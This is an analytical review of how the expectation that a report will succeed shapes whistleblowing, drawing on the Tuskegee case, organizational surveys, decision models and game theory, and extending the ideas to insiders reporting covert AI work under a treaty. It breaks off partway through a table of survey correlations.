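# Perceived efficacy of reporting: how the expectation that a report will work shapes whistleblowing, from workplaces to AI treaty verification

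## Reporting, silence and the belief that a report will work

Whistleblowing is the reporting of an organization's wrongdoing by its current or former members. Many people who see wrongdoing at work never report it, some because they fear what would happen to them and others because they think a report would do no good. Perceived efficacy is a potential reporter's belief about how much a report would raise the chance that someone corrects the wrong. The idea comes from research on ordinary workplaces, but it also matters for AI governance, since an international agreement to limit AI development would be hard to police if the people who knew about hidden work saw no point in telling anyone.

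Peter Buxtun had to make a guess of this kind in 1966. He worked for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco, where he traced people who might have caught syphilis and persuaded them to get tested. In the coffee room he overheard a colleague say that a doctor had given penicillin to a patient in Alabama, and that Service officials were upset because the man was a subject in a study that depended on leaving him untreated. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* recounts that Buxtun telephoned the Communicable Disease Center, today's CDC, and received about ten reports on the study. Since 1932 the Service had studied nearly 400 Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee area, telling them only that they had "bad blood". Penicillin could easily cure the disease by 1943, but the researchers withheld it.

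The officials who could stop the study were the people running it. In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, who headed the Service's venereal disease section, and asked whether the men knew what the study was. Brown drafted a reply but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 he summoned Buxtun to Atlanta, where John Cutler, an assistant surgeon general, berated him. Buxtun wrote again in November 1968. Brown did not answer, but in the spring of 1969 he convened a panel that included experts from outside the Service, and it decided against stopping the study. Buxtun had left the Service by then. He went to law school and started describing the study to journalists he knew, one of whom brushed him off. Another, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press, asked to see documents. Her colleague Jean Heller published the story on 25 July 1972, and the study ended about four months later, according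 to Alabama Public Radio's *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies* (2024). A $10 million settlement and new federal rules on medical research followed.

Buxtun had much the same facts throughout those six years, and the outcome seems to have changed mostly because he took them to different people. This is only one case, though, and much of the account rests on his own memory half a century later. It also doesn't fit a simple claim that people give up once a report fails, because Buxtun kept going. A handful of others objected to the study over the decades, including Bill Jenkins, a CDC epidemiologist, but none of them persisted as long. Anyone who read the same reports and stayed silent because complaining seemed useless would have left no trace in the historical record.

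### Who reports, and to whom

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gave the standard definition of whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organization of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers", made "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". The last phrase makes potential efficacy part of the definition. A nurse who tells her sister about falsified records is not a whistleblower unless her sister might be able to do something about them. Near and Miceli also hold that whistleblowers, by definition, lack the authority to fix the problem alone, which is why the decision to report depends so much on their beliefs about other people.

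The phrase "may be able" doesn't specify whether the reporter or an outside observer judges the ability. This matters when researchers use the definition in a questionnaire. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, reproduce a survey version in which the report must go to "a person or a body that has the ability to change the practice". Respondents read the definition and then state whether they are whistleblowers. Someone who complained to a manager she thought powerless could honestly answer no. Part of any link between perceived efficacy and reporting in such a survey could therefore come from the wording of the question. The same wording excludes anonymous reports, which is a large exclusion if fear also affects reporting. Surveys in the tradition of the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that has questioned government employees since the 1980s,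 partly avoid this problem. Respondents say first what wrongdoing they saw and then what they did about it, though researchers still count only reports to a valid recipient.

Internal reporting goes to a recipient, meaning the person or body that gets the report, inside the organization, such as a manager, a safety deputy or an elected employee representative. External reporting goes to anyone outside it, such as the police, a regulator, a newspaper or a campaigning group. Scholars once disagreed about whether internal complaints were whistleblowing, and some reserved the word for people who went public. Near and Miceli counted both kinds, partly because any report shows that somebody knows about the wrong and means to stop it, and partly because researchers have to study the two together to learn how they differ. The broader usage makes more sense here because Buxtun's letters to Brown and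 the documents he gave Lederer were both attempts to stop the same study.

Perceived efficacy depends on who receives the report. The same employee may think a complaint to management is hopeless but a complaint to a regulator is promising. Near and Miceli predict that people will report outside the organization when internal complaints have failed or look less effective, and also when they fear the internal consequences or do not know the internal procedure. Only some of these reasons concern efficacy, so a shift towards outside recipients does not by itself prove that people have lost faith in internal ones.

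Much of the relevant research concerns voice, a broader idea than whistleblowing. *Voice vs. silence* gives the usual definition, which *Investigating voice in action teams* credits to the organizational scholar Morrison. Voice is an employee's informal, discretionary communication of ideas, concerns or information about problems "to persons who might be able to take appropriate action", with the aim of improvement. Suggesting a better shift rota is voice. Reporting fraud also qualifies on a loose reading, and Near and Miceli call whistleblowing a form of voice, but other writers keep the two apart. The stakes differ enough that a finding about rota suggestions should count for less as evidence about reporting fraud, and for even less about reporting a state secret.

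In this literature, silence means withholding concerns from people who seem capable of changing things. Pinder and Harlos (2001) introduced the concept in its current form in *Employee silence*. Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary of that paper, explains that under their definition an employee who complains all evening to family, or all day to colleagues who can change nothing, is still silent. Researchers call silence out of resignation acquiescent and silence out of fear defensive, and the two can look identical to a manager.

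### Perceived efficacy and its neighbours

Perceived efficacy is how much an employee believes a report would raise the chance that someone corrects the wrong. If an auditor will find the wrong next week anyway, a report adds little, even if the recipient would act on it. In 1966, the chance that anyone would correct the wrong at Tuskegee without a report must have looked close to nil, because the study had already run for 34 years and about a dozen articles in medical journals had described it without causing a stir. Futility, the low end of the scale, is the belief that a report would change nothing, or too little to matter.

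Self-efficacy, by contrast, is confidence in one's own ability to make a report well. Buxtun had plenty of it. In Atlanta he answered Cutler by reading aloud the admission in one of Cutler's own reports that the men would not have joined without the promise of burial expenses. This made the people in the room nervous but changed nothing. Some measures mix the two beliefs. *Inclusive climates and employee voice behavior*, for example, uses a measure of "voice efficacy" that combines a person's competence at speaking up with the expectation of good results. A low score on such a measure might reflect an employee's hesitancy or an employer's unwillingness to listen. These problems need different remedies, since training can help a hesitant employee but will not make a manager listen.

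A belief that a report will work can also be wrong. Near (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, counts a report as effective if it gets the wrongdoing stopped, and complained that there was barely any research on the conditions for this. Without that research, it is hard to tell whether employees who expect reporting to achieve nothing are too pessimistic or well informed. The reaction of the journalist with the pizza was a poor guide to how the press would respond to Buxtun, since another journalist, Lederer, listened to him about a month later.

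Expecting a report to work is different from expecting to be safe from retaliation. Buxtun expected his complaint to cost him his job and sent it anyway. His boss, who saw the report before it was sent, asked him to "forget my name" when the reprisals came, because he had a wife and children and wanted to stay employed. As Buxtun remembers it, the boss expressed this fear but offered no view on whether the complaint would succeed. Near and Miceli also treat the two expectations as separate, since an employee may expect a report to succeed but bring punishment, or to fail without bringing any. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, likewise distinguishes workers' assessments of whether speaking out is effective from their assessments of whether it is safe. In practice the two will often go together, because a boss who punishes complaints is unlikely to act on them.

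Published studies do not always keep these distinctions. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of factors associated with the intention to report. It lists self-efficacy under personal beliefs and gives perceived personal costs a separate heading. Under "outcome expectancies", however, it groups the impact and effectiveness of a report with its effects on the reporter's career and the hostility it might provoke. A study that finds that outcome expectancies matter may therefore have measured hope that the problem would be corrected, fear of reprisal, or both, and readers have to check the questions it used to tell which.

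### Four beliefs inside one

An employee who expects a report to work assumes four things: that it will reach someone who believes it, that the recipient is willing to act, that the recipient is able to act, and that the correction will last. Separating these assumptions is useful because each can fail while the others hold. The division is a way to sort evidence and does not come from any survey.

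A report may fail at the start because nobody takes it seriously. Near and Miceli suggest that people with low self-esteem may not expect others to believe them, and so see less point in reporting than a more confident colleague in the same position. Whether a report is taken seriously also depends on how strong the evidence is and whether other people see the conduct as wrong. The Tuskegee officials, for example, denied that leaving the men untreated was wrong, though they did not dispute that it had happened.

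Willingness is the recipient's readiness to take up a report and act on it. Near and Miceli argue that a well-publicized complaint channel raises perceived efficacy because it suggests that the leadership wants to hear about problems. That is plausible, but a hotline costs little to set up, and employees who have seen earlier complaints go unanswered have better evidence of the leadership's willingness than a poster advertising the hotline.

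A recipient's ability is the power, access and expertise to establish the facts and get the wrong corrected, which even an honest and sympathetic recipient may lack. According to Near and Miceli, distrust of the recipient's ability lowers perceived efficacy, and employees base their trust on what they can observe, including the experiences of earlier whistleblowers and the backlog of complaints. A recipient can also have this ability indirectly. Heller had no authority over the Public Health Service, but publication brought in Congress and the courts, which did. For similar reasons, Huang (2023), in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, proposes a model that includes personnel practices and institutions such as unions and collective bargaining, as well as the immediate boss.

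The belief that a correction will last gets the least attention of the four. A manager may stop a practice while people are watching and resume it later. The Tuskegee study ended for good, and the federal rules that followed made a repeat less likely, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot count on such reforms. Doubts about whether a correction will last should matter most where the wrongdoer can easily move the work elsewhere.

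Because a report has to get past all four points, moderate doubts add up. If an employee thinks a report has an 80 percent chance of passing each point once it has passed the earlier ones, the chance of a lasting correction is about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the recipient plainly cannot act, the chance falls to almost nothing, and better training for reporters or warmer words from the recipient will not raise it much.

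### Insiders and international verification

An international verification body checks whether states keep an agreement. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Several proposals for an AI treaty would create a similar body. It would have to look for covert AI work, meaning AI research or development that a party hides and that the agreement either forbids or requires states to declare.

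Insiders could help verify an AI treaty because they may know things that inspectors have trouble seeing. A large data centre is hard to conceal, but one training a forbidden model may look much like one doing permitted work from the outside. The engineers inside know which it is. They may also know of a site that their government never declared, or of a result that makes a small, inconspicuous project important. A good tip could help inspectors decide where to look. Its value would depend on what they would have found anyway and whether they can check it, since an insider can be mistaken and a rival state can plant a false tip.

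An engineer in that position would face the same four guesses as Buxtun, with more reason to doubt that a report would work. The recipient is abroad, may need the accused government's consent to enter the site, and will probably have to rely on other governments to get the work stopped. A state that loses one facility may open another. Fear would presumably be greater too, making it even more important to distinguish silence caused by fear from silence caused by a belief that reporting is futile.

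The first question is how far the belief that a report will work, as distinct from fear, determines whether people who see wrongdoing report it. The second is whether insiders would tell a verification body more about covert AI work if they thought it was willing and able to act. The evidence on why people report comes overwhelmingly from employees of companies, hospitals and public agencies, so applying it to a treaty body is a large extrapolation.

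## How expected correction enters the decision to report

Most theories of whistleblowing take their account of the decision from expectancy theory, which the psychologist Victor Vroom published in 1964 to explain what makes people put effort into their work. Expectancy is how likely a person thinks an action is to produce some immediate result. Instrumentality is how far that result would bring about further consequences, and valence is how good or bad those consequences would be in the person's own eyes. The three combine like this:

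motive to act = sum of (expectancy × value) over all the immediate results

value of a result = sum of (instrumentality × valence) over all its consequences

Near and Miceli applied the theory to whistleblowing. A report might immediately get managers' attention, inform the public of the wrongdoing, or reveal who complained. Further consequences include changes in the firm's practices, retaliation, and support or coldness from family and colleagues. Suppose an engineer knows her firm skips brake tests. She thinks a complaint has a 50 percent chance of getting management's attention, and that attention would have a 60 percent chance of bringing the tests back, so by that route a complaint has a 30 percent chance of working. The complaint will probably also reveal her name, which would make it harder for managers to dismiss her but easier for them to punish her.

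The theory doesn't require people to be selfish, since the engineer may care a great deal about drivers she will never meet. But it starts from someone who already has an action in mind, so it doesn't explain how she came to see the skipped tests as wrong, or as her business.

### From noticing a wrong to reporting it

Stage models are an attempt to fill that gap. In Near and Miceli's version, the observer first decides whether the conduct is wrong and then whether to report it. The organization then decides whether to stop the conduct and whether to punish the reporter. Expected correction affects the observer's decision to report, as do the seriousness of the wrong, knowledge of where to take a complaint, the lack of any other remedy, and the personal consequences of reporting. She therefore has to forecast both of the organization's decisions before she makes her own. The sequence can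 also start again. If her manager ignores her, she may go to a regulator, and she then needs a new forecast.

Miceli and Near later worked with colleagues on a model that treats whistleblowing as prosocial behaviour, which goes beyond a person's formal duties and aims to benefit others. *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention* (Odri, Volarov and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2008 version as having three phases. In the first, the observer asks whether a violation has occurred and whether someone in particular is responsible for reporting it. In the second, she considers the harm to the organization and whether the organization usually responds to irregularities. In the third, she weighs gains against losses and asks whether acting is up to her and whether it would change anything.

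On this account, an observer in the middle phase is more likely to report if the organization fails to act. A record of inaction makes the wrong less likely to stop by itself, so a report has more to add, but it also makes the organization less likely to listen. Whether inaction encourages or discourages reporting depends on which of these two likelihoods falls further. It may also depend on whether the observer can tell someone outside the organization.

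Odri and colleagues link the final phase to locus of control, a person's general belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions. In their survey of 220 adults in Serbia, people with a stronger sense of control at work said they would be more willing to report, both inside and outside the organization. This is a rather distant proxy for perceived efficacy, because someone can agree with a scale item such as one saying that a job is what you make of it and still think the local regulator is ineffective.

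The order of the stages is also in some doubt. People who conclude that they can do nothing may persuade themselves that the conduct isn't wrong, since that is more comfortable than knowing about a wrong and not acting. If so, they would drop out at the first stage for a reason that belongs to a later one. A survey that questions only people who say they saw wrongdoing would miss them, and would understate how often people stay silent because they think reporting is futile.

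Later cost-benefit accounts put less emphasis on the order in which people make these judgments. *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010) proposes that people weigh all the factors together into a single "benefit-to-cost differential", which drives their intention to report. The study looked at failing IT projects, where managers may hesitate to pass bad news upwards. Data from 159 experienced IT project managers largely supported the proposal, because the differential statistically accounted for most of the links between the factors studied and the intention to report. The same pattern would also appear if managers decided first and then rated the benefits to match. And because the differential subtracts costs from benefits, a low score could reflect either doubt that reporting would work or fear of the consequences.

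### A simple model with numbers

It helps to write the comparison down with the benefits and costs kept apart. The model below is an illustration. The numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated them from data. A person reports if

D × V + E > q × L

D measures perceived efficacy as the chance of correction with a report minus the chance without one. V is how much the person values the correction, and E is how much she values having acted, regardless of the outcome. q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss she would suffer from it. V, E and L share an arbitrary unit, so only their relative sizes matter.

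The engineer's expectations can be split into the four beliefs described earlier. She sees a 0.8 chance that the recipient will believe her, a 0.6 chance that it is willing to act if it believes her, a 0.5 chance that it is able to act if it is willing, and a 0.5 chance that the tests stay restored if it gets them restored. Multiplying these gives 0.12. Let V be 100 and E be 2, and suppose she sees a 0.3 chance of retaliation, with a loss to her of 50, so that q × L is 15.

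| Situation | Chance of correction with a report | Chance without one | D × V + E | q × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 0.12 | 0 | 14 | 15 | Silent |
| Willingness rises to 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 20 | 15 | Reports |
| As above, but the wrong may be corrected anyway | 0.18 | 0.06 | 14 | 15 | Silent |

At the start she stays silent by a narrow margin. If a new head of safety makes her more confident that the recipient is willing to act, raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the total rises to 0.18 and she reports. In the last row she also thinks there is a 6 percent chance that somebody will restore the tests even if she doesn't report. Her confidence in the recipient is the same as in the row above, but the report now adds only 0.12, so she stays silent.

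The last row takes 0.18 as the total chance of correction if she reports, including the chance that the problem would have been corrected anyway. This fits a case where the other route runs through the same recipient. If the other route were independent, such as an insurer making its own checks, her report would still add about 0.17 and she would send it. Knowing only that other safeguards exist therefore doesn't help much in estimating D, because they make the report redundant if they would succeed in the same cases but barely affect D if they work separately.

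### Weak links and trade-offs

Because the four beliefs are multiplied together, the total cannot exceed the weakest one. If the engineer thought the recipient had only a 0.05 chance of being able to act, the left side of the formula would be only 7, against a cost of 15, even if she were certain of the other three. For the same reason, a small increase in the weakest belief raises the total more than the same increase in any other. From her original estimates, adding 0.1 to her belief that the recipient will believe her raises the total from 0.12 to 0.135, while adding 0.1 to her belief that the recipient can act raises it to 0.144.

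Protection and efficacy can substitute for each other when someone is close to reporting. The engineer starts one unit short of reporting. She would report if D rose from 0.12 to a little over 0.13, or if a confidentiality promise cut the chance of retaliation, q, from 30 percent to 27 percent. One percentage point of D is worth two points of q to her because she values the correction twice as much as avoiding retaliation. A reformer could reasonably choose whichever change was easier to provide.

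This stops working at the extremes. If D is zero, only E can offset the expected loss, so she would speak only if protection brought that loss below 2. If E is also zero, even perfect safety gives her no reason to report. Near and Miceli similarly suggested that efficacy may be a necessary condition for reporting, so that people would consider the risk of retaliation only if they expected the report to succeed. They drew on early studies that had linked willingness to complain again to changes in managers' attitudes and not to retaliation. The formula gives their result when E is zero and a weaker version of it otherwise.

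The terms are also more closely related than the notation implies. Near and Miceli argue that a serious wrong raises perceived efficacy because other people are more likely to think it worth attention, so a high V tends to bring a higher D. They also expect people to accept retaliation if the wrong is important enough. Retaliation also depends on the recipient. Odri and colleagues found that people with more fear of retaliation were less willing to report internally but more willing to report externally. This may be because frightened employees look for a recipient their boss does not control. The respondents were a convenience sample answering a hypothetical question, so the finding shows only that the pattern is possible. Still, anyone using the formula should estimate both D and q separately for each recipient.

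### When other people might report

Often several people know about the same wrong. If one report is enough, each has a reason to leave it to the others, because a second report adds nothing. Suppose the engineer is at the point where she would report, with D at 0.18, and a colleague has a 50 percent chance of reporting the same thing. Her own report is then redundant half the time, so D falls to 0.09 and she stays silent. Even a chance of about 28 percent would be enough to stop her from reporting. The colleague may be making the same calculation about her, in which case both may stay silent.

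Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, tested this with a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a pot of money and the others can reject the offer. The proposer and some of the responders (the insiders) knew how large the pot was, but the other responders (the outsiders) did not. When the pot was small, insiders had a financial reason to say so, since outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. When it was large, only concern for the outsiders could explain speaking up. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, reports that the presence of other potential whistleblowers severely reduced disclosure when the motive was purely altruistic. When insiders stood to gain from disclosure, they did not leave it to others, even though free-riding would have paid them more.

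The formula fits only the altruistic half of that result. An insider with money at stake also has a lower D when someone else might speak, so she should also be less likely to report. Perhaps people are less willing to trust others with their own money than with a stranger's. Although a laboratory game leaves out careers, colleagues and lawyers, ordinary whistleblowing looks more like the altruistic case because reporters seldom profit from it.

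Evidence from a real workplace supports this. Fradera (2012), in *When do people whistle-blow?*, summarizes a survey by Miceli, Near and two colleagues that collected 3,288 questionnaires from a military base. People who had seen wrongdoing were less likely to report it if they thought someone else would. This need not be free-riding, since an employee who saw only part of what happened might sensibly assume that a colleague with a better view would come forward. The same survey found that people with stronger evidence reported more.

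All of this assumes that one report is enough, but sometimes a recipient will not act on one person's word. In that case, expecting a colleague to report can make the engineer more likely to report. Suppose a single report has a 6 percent chance of getting the tests restored, and two reports together have a 30 percent chance. If she is sure her colleague will stay silent, D is 0.06 and she stays silent too. If she is sure her colleague will report, her own report raises the chance from 6 to 30 percent, so D is 0.24 and she reports.

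Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model something similar for victims of a powerful abuser. When the punishment for a convicted abuser is large compared with what he gains from the crime, each victim's decision to report makes reporting more attractive to the others. But an abuser who has harmed one person also becomes less inclined to harm another. A victim can therefore infer that the people around her are less likely to be victims, and so less likely to back her up. People end up basing their reports more on what they expect others to do than on what they know. Their reports can become almost uninformative, and crime becomes very likely. One remedy Pei and Strulovici give, which follows from their assumptions, is to reduce the punishment.

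So expecting others to report lowers D when one report is enough and raises it when the recipient wants corroboration. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of recipient she faces cannot tell whether her colleagues' knowledge of the problem gives her more or less reason to report.

### Reporting without hope of success

Some people report because they think they must, even if they expect nothing to change. An engineer like this would report the brakes because she believes keeping quiet would make her a party to what the firm is doing, whatever the odds of getting the tests restored. Others report because their job requires it. Near and Miceli point out that internal auditors and ombudsmen may have to report certain wrongs. The main objection to the theories is that they greatly overstate how much expected correction explains if many whistleblowers report for these reasons.

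The formula accounts for the objection through E. When D is zero, the person reports whenever E exceeds q × L, so in the running example an E of 16 would be enough. E can include a sense of duty, a wish to avoid complicity, loyalty to the victims, the satisfaction of putting something on record, or spite, if someone reports mainly to hurt an employer he hates. It can also be negative, for a person who thinks informing on colleagues is shameful even when it works.

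Rescuing the theory this way can make it impossible to disprove, because E can be adjusted to fit any case. If someone reports a hopeless case, the theorist can say that her E was high. If someone stays silent about a case that looked sure to succeed, the theorist can say that his was low or negative. The problem is worst when researchers infer E from the behaviour they are trying to explain, and it largely goes away when they ask people about duty separately, before knowing who reported.

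The theory can also be tested without measuring E. Expected correction can change a person's decision only if q × L is larger than E but smaller than V + E. Anyone with a greater sense of duty reports at any D, and anyone for whom even certain success would not outweigh q × L stays silent at any D. If an experimenter changes only the recipient's record of acting on reports, people between these two groups should respond and the rest should not. If nobody responded, it would mean that the middle group is nearly empty and that perceived efficacy hardly matters in that population.

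A person's choice of recipient is another clue to motive. Someone who only wants to have done her duty might be content with any official channel, even a powerless one, while someone who wants the wrong to stop will look for a recipient who can stop it. Peter Buxtun's turn from officials to journalists suggests that he cared about the result, but a demanding sense of duty might also require a person to keep going until the wrong ends.

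E may also depend on D. Many people think nobody has a duty to do something pointless, particularly if it would harm their family. For them, a lower chance of correction would also weaken the duty to report, so the formula would understate how much futility matters. Others may feel a stronger duty when every official has failed. Adding E to D × V simplifies the arithmetic by treating duty as independent of the chance of correction, which is probably wrong for a fair number of people.

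### The price of a predictable response

So far, a recipient's greater willingness to act has always made reporting more attractive, but in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel give a reason to doubt that it always does. Their model is a game with three players. An agent, such as a plant manager, may misbehave. A monitor, such as an employee, can see whether he does. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to use the monitor's messages to decide where to intervene, but cannot verify them. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

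If a regulator inspects after every complaint and never otherwise, a manager who sees inspectors arrive knows that somebody complained. If only one employee knew about the problem, he also knows who. He can threaten to retaliate if she reports, and she can stay safe by keeping quiet, in which case he never has to carry out the threat. In the model, employees therefore stop reporting when the regulator is too responsive to their complaints.

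The remedy is to respond in a way that reveals less about whether anyone complained. Suppose workers at 10 of 100 plants complain. The regulator inspects 7 of those 10 plants and 18 of the other 90, chosen at random. A manager whose plant is inspected then knows there is only a 28 percent chance (7 in 25) that someone there complained. If managers punish a suspect after every inspection, most of the people they punish will have said nothing. The managers lose useful staff, and employees learn that silence doesn't protect them, so the threat of punishment does managers more harm and deters fewer complaints.

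To provide this cover, the regulator leaves three complaints unanswered and sends 18 inspections to plants where nobody complained. A complaint now raises the chance of an inspection from 20 percent to 70 percent, a gain of 50 percentage points where it used to be 100. In the formula, the regulator has given up some D to reduce q × L. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the wrongdoer can work out who reported. The cover matters a great deal when two people know the secret, and much less when two hundred do. An inspectorate that already makes routine or random visits gets some of this cover without extra effort, provided the visits prompted by complaints look like the others.

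Promising to act on every report in order to encourage reporting raises perceived efficacy, but it may also frighten off the people with the best information, because they are often few and easy to identify. The theory concerns visible, prompt and predictable action that a wrongdoer can trace to a source. It isn't a reason to ignore complaints in general.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also warn against judging a policy by the number of complaints, which may fall because misconduct has fallen or because threats of retaliation have become more effective. They show that a principal can still evaluate its policies using reports it cannot verify, if it accounts for how each policy changes what people are willing to report.

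Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, applied the idea of cover at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to a summary on VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisors, and randomly assigned them either to plain questions or to hard garbling, a method that automatically records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers complain, and the system also records complaints for a fifth of the other 940, which is 188. The firm sees 248 complaints, and because it knows how often the system adds one, it can estimate that about 60 workers complained. A supervisor who learns that a particular worker's answer was recorded as a complaint cannot tell whether that worker actually complained.

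Garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290 percent, from a base of 1.5 percent of workers, and reports of sexual harassment by 271 percent, from 1.8 percent. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45 percent, from 9.9 percent. Workers were randomly assigned to a method, so the difference very likely comes from the method itself. It suggests that direct questions missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to disclose when their answers were garbled. However, these workers were answering a phone survey and did not have to start a complaint themselves. The experiment also changed how exposed they were, and did not test whether expecting the firm to act on each answer would have led them to disclose more or less.

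## Evidence from employees who saw wrongdoing

If perceived efficacy affects the decision to report, people who saw wrongdoing and reported it should have been more confident that reporting would work than people who saw it and kept quiet. Few researchers have compared these two groups directly. In some of the largest surveys, researchers instead asked employees who kept quiet why they had not reported.

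### Surveys of US federal employees

In December 1980 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board sent a questionnaire to about 13,000 randomly chosen employees of 15 federal agencies, and 8,592 replied. In 1983 it asked employees across the whole executive branch similar questions and got 4,897 replies. Both times it asked whether people had personally observed, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in the past 12 months, and told them not to count rumours or newspaper stories. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares the results for the 14 agencies that took part in both surveys.

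| | 1980 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who saw wrongdoing in the past year | 45% | 25% |
| Of those, the share who told nobody | 70% | 69% |
| Silent observers who said nothing would be done to correct it | 53% | 53% |
| Silent observers who said they feared reprisal | 20% | 37% |
| Reporters whose identity stayed unknown | 24% | 41% |
| Identified reporters who claimed reprisals or threats of them | 20% | 23% |

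In both years, the most common reason for silence was the belief that nothing would be done. About 37 percent of all employees who saw wrongdoing stayed silent and gave this reason, more than the 30 percent or so who reported. The 37 percent figure may overstate the effect of this belief, because people could give several reasons, and some who gave this one would presumably have stayed silent even if they had expected action.

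The rows on fear also suggest caution about stated reasons. The share of silent observers who cited fear of reprisal nearly doubled in under three years, yet the share of observers who stayed silent hardly changed. If stated reasons closely matched the causes of silence, such a large rise in fear should have produced more silence, unless something offset it. Anonymous reporting may have offset it, since many more reporters went unidentified in 1983. Or the 1983 observers may have been a different group, since far fewer people said they had seen wrongdoing. Whatever the explanation, the number of people who cite a reason, whether fear or futility, is a poor guide to how much silence it causes.

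A more basic problem is that the Board asked only the people who had stayed silent for their reasons. If half the people who reported had also expected nothing to come of it, that expectation would be just as common among them as among the silent, and it would not help explain who reported.

In both surveys, more than half of the observers said the most serious problem they had seen was waste, either from a badly managed programme or from buying unnecessary or deficient goods and services. An employee who thinks a complaint won't fix a badly run programme may well be right, because fixing it could take new managers or a new budget. Someone who sees a colleague stealing has better reason to expect a report to lead to a correction. The 53 percent figure therefore partly reflects how hard it is to fix waste in large bureaucracies, and it might be quite different for bribery or a secret laboratory.

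The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board ran further surveys in 1992 and 2010, with 13,432 and about 42,000 respondents. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), the Board's report, concludes that saving lives mattered more to employees than punishment or reward, and that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more than fear of unpleasant consequences for themselves. This fits a model in which people care about how serious the wrong is and whether reporting could correct it. But only 11 percent of the 2010 respondents had seen wrongdoing in the past year, so most were probably judging a decision they had not recently faced. The ranking is also the more flattering one to give, because it lets people attribute their silence to the agency's inaction rather than to concern for their own careers.

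### Reporters compared with silent observers

A better test compares observers who reported wrongdoing with those who did not. Miceli and Near (1985) did this in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, using data from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations. They used discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of characteristics that best separates the groups. Observers were more likely to have reported if they had convincing evidence, if the wrongdoing was serious, and if it affected them directly. Those who reported were more likely to go outside the organization if the organization seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation.

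The 8,600 employees are the same ones who answered the Board's 1980 questionnaire, so this analysis shouldn't count as a separate study. The results could reflect perceived efficacy, since a recipient is more likely to believe good evidence and to act on a serious wrong. They could equally arise because good evidence makes the observer surer that something wrong happened, and a serious wrong gives her more reason to report even when the report is unlikely to work.

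Miceli and Near also found that employees who knew more about official complaint channels were more likely to have reported wrongdoing. This finding, which some researchers cite as support for the role of perceived efficacy, is weak evidence for it because employees can know how to use a channel and still think it useless. Employees also learn about the channels by using them, so the reporting may have led to the knowledge.

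A 1988 study by the same two researchers compared whole organizations and found more reporting where more of the staff believed that reporting was effective. This comparison is less affected by silent employees' excuses, because one person's excuse barely changes the average for a workforce. But the study doesn't show whether employees report because they believe in the system or believe in it because they have seen reports succeed. Organizations that handle complaints well may also be safer places to complain, which could explain some of the extra reporting.

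The strongest result for actual reporting comes from the military base survey that Miceli, Near and two colleagues published in 2012. They measured leverage, meaning how much influence a person had in the particular situation. In Fradera's example, a finance specialist who notices budget irregularities would be well placed to raise them, but her expertise would not help her much with a complaint about age discrimination. According to Bjørkelo and Bye, leverage had an odds ratio of 2.34 for reporting, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.89 to 2.90. If 30 percent of observers would otherwise report, multiplying the odds by 2.34 raises that to about 50 percent. A proactive personality, meaning a general tendency to take the initiative, had an odds ratio of 1.43, though the comparison is rough because the two measures may use different scales.

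Leverage is close to perceived efficacy but not identical. The finance specialist can expect people to take her seriously, which a successful report requires, but she can infer less from her leverage about whether the recipient has the power to get the money back. Leverage may also protect her, since an employer will hesitate to punish an expert it needs, and her expertise probably gives her better evidence. Part of the association may therefore come from safety or better evidence. The association is still large, and unlike most results in this field, it concerns what people said they had done about wrongdoing they had seen.

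### A survey of accountants

The closest measure of perceived efficacy comes from a survey of accountants in Jose Casal's doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, *Antecedents of employee responses to organizational wrongdoing* (1992). In December 1988 the National Association of Accountants mailed questionnaires to 3,000 randomly chosen members in the private sector. Only 613 replied, and Casal's agreement with the association ruled out a second mailing. He concentrated on 240 accountants who knew of uncorrected wrongdoing, either fraud on the company's behalf, such as overstating revenue, or fraud against the company that someone had reported without getting it resolved.

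Casal asked accountants what would happen if they reported unethical or illegal activities to each of six recipients: superiors, an internal auditor, an audit committee, an outside auditor, government agencies and the news media. The possible answers ranged from the problem being resolved to nobody reviewing it. This question comes very close to measuring how likely accountants thought correction would be if they reported. It doesn't measure how likely they thought correction would be without a report. It also concerns a hypothetical problem, and accountants might have had quite different expectations for the fraud they actually knew about. A similar question covered the personal consequences of reporting, with answers ranging from getting credit to suffering a reprisal.

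The outcome was how likely the accountants said they were to report the wrongdoing, or to leave the company because of it. The table gives the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The reporting columns refer to accountants' intentions if they stayed with the company.

| Expectation | Intends to report inside | Intends to report outside | Intends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
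| Inside reports work | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.34 |
| Outside reports work | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Retaliation for inside reports | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
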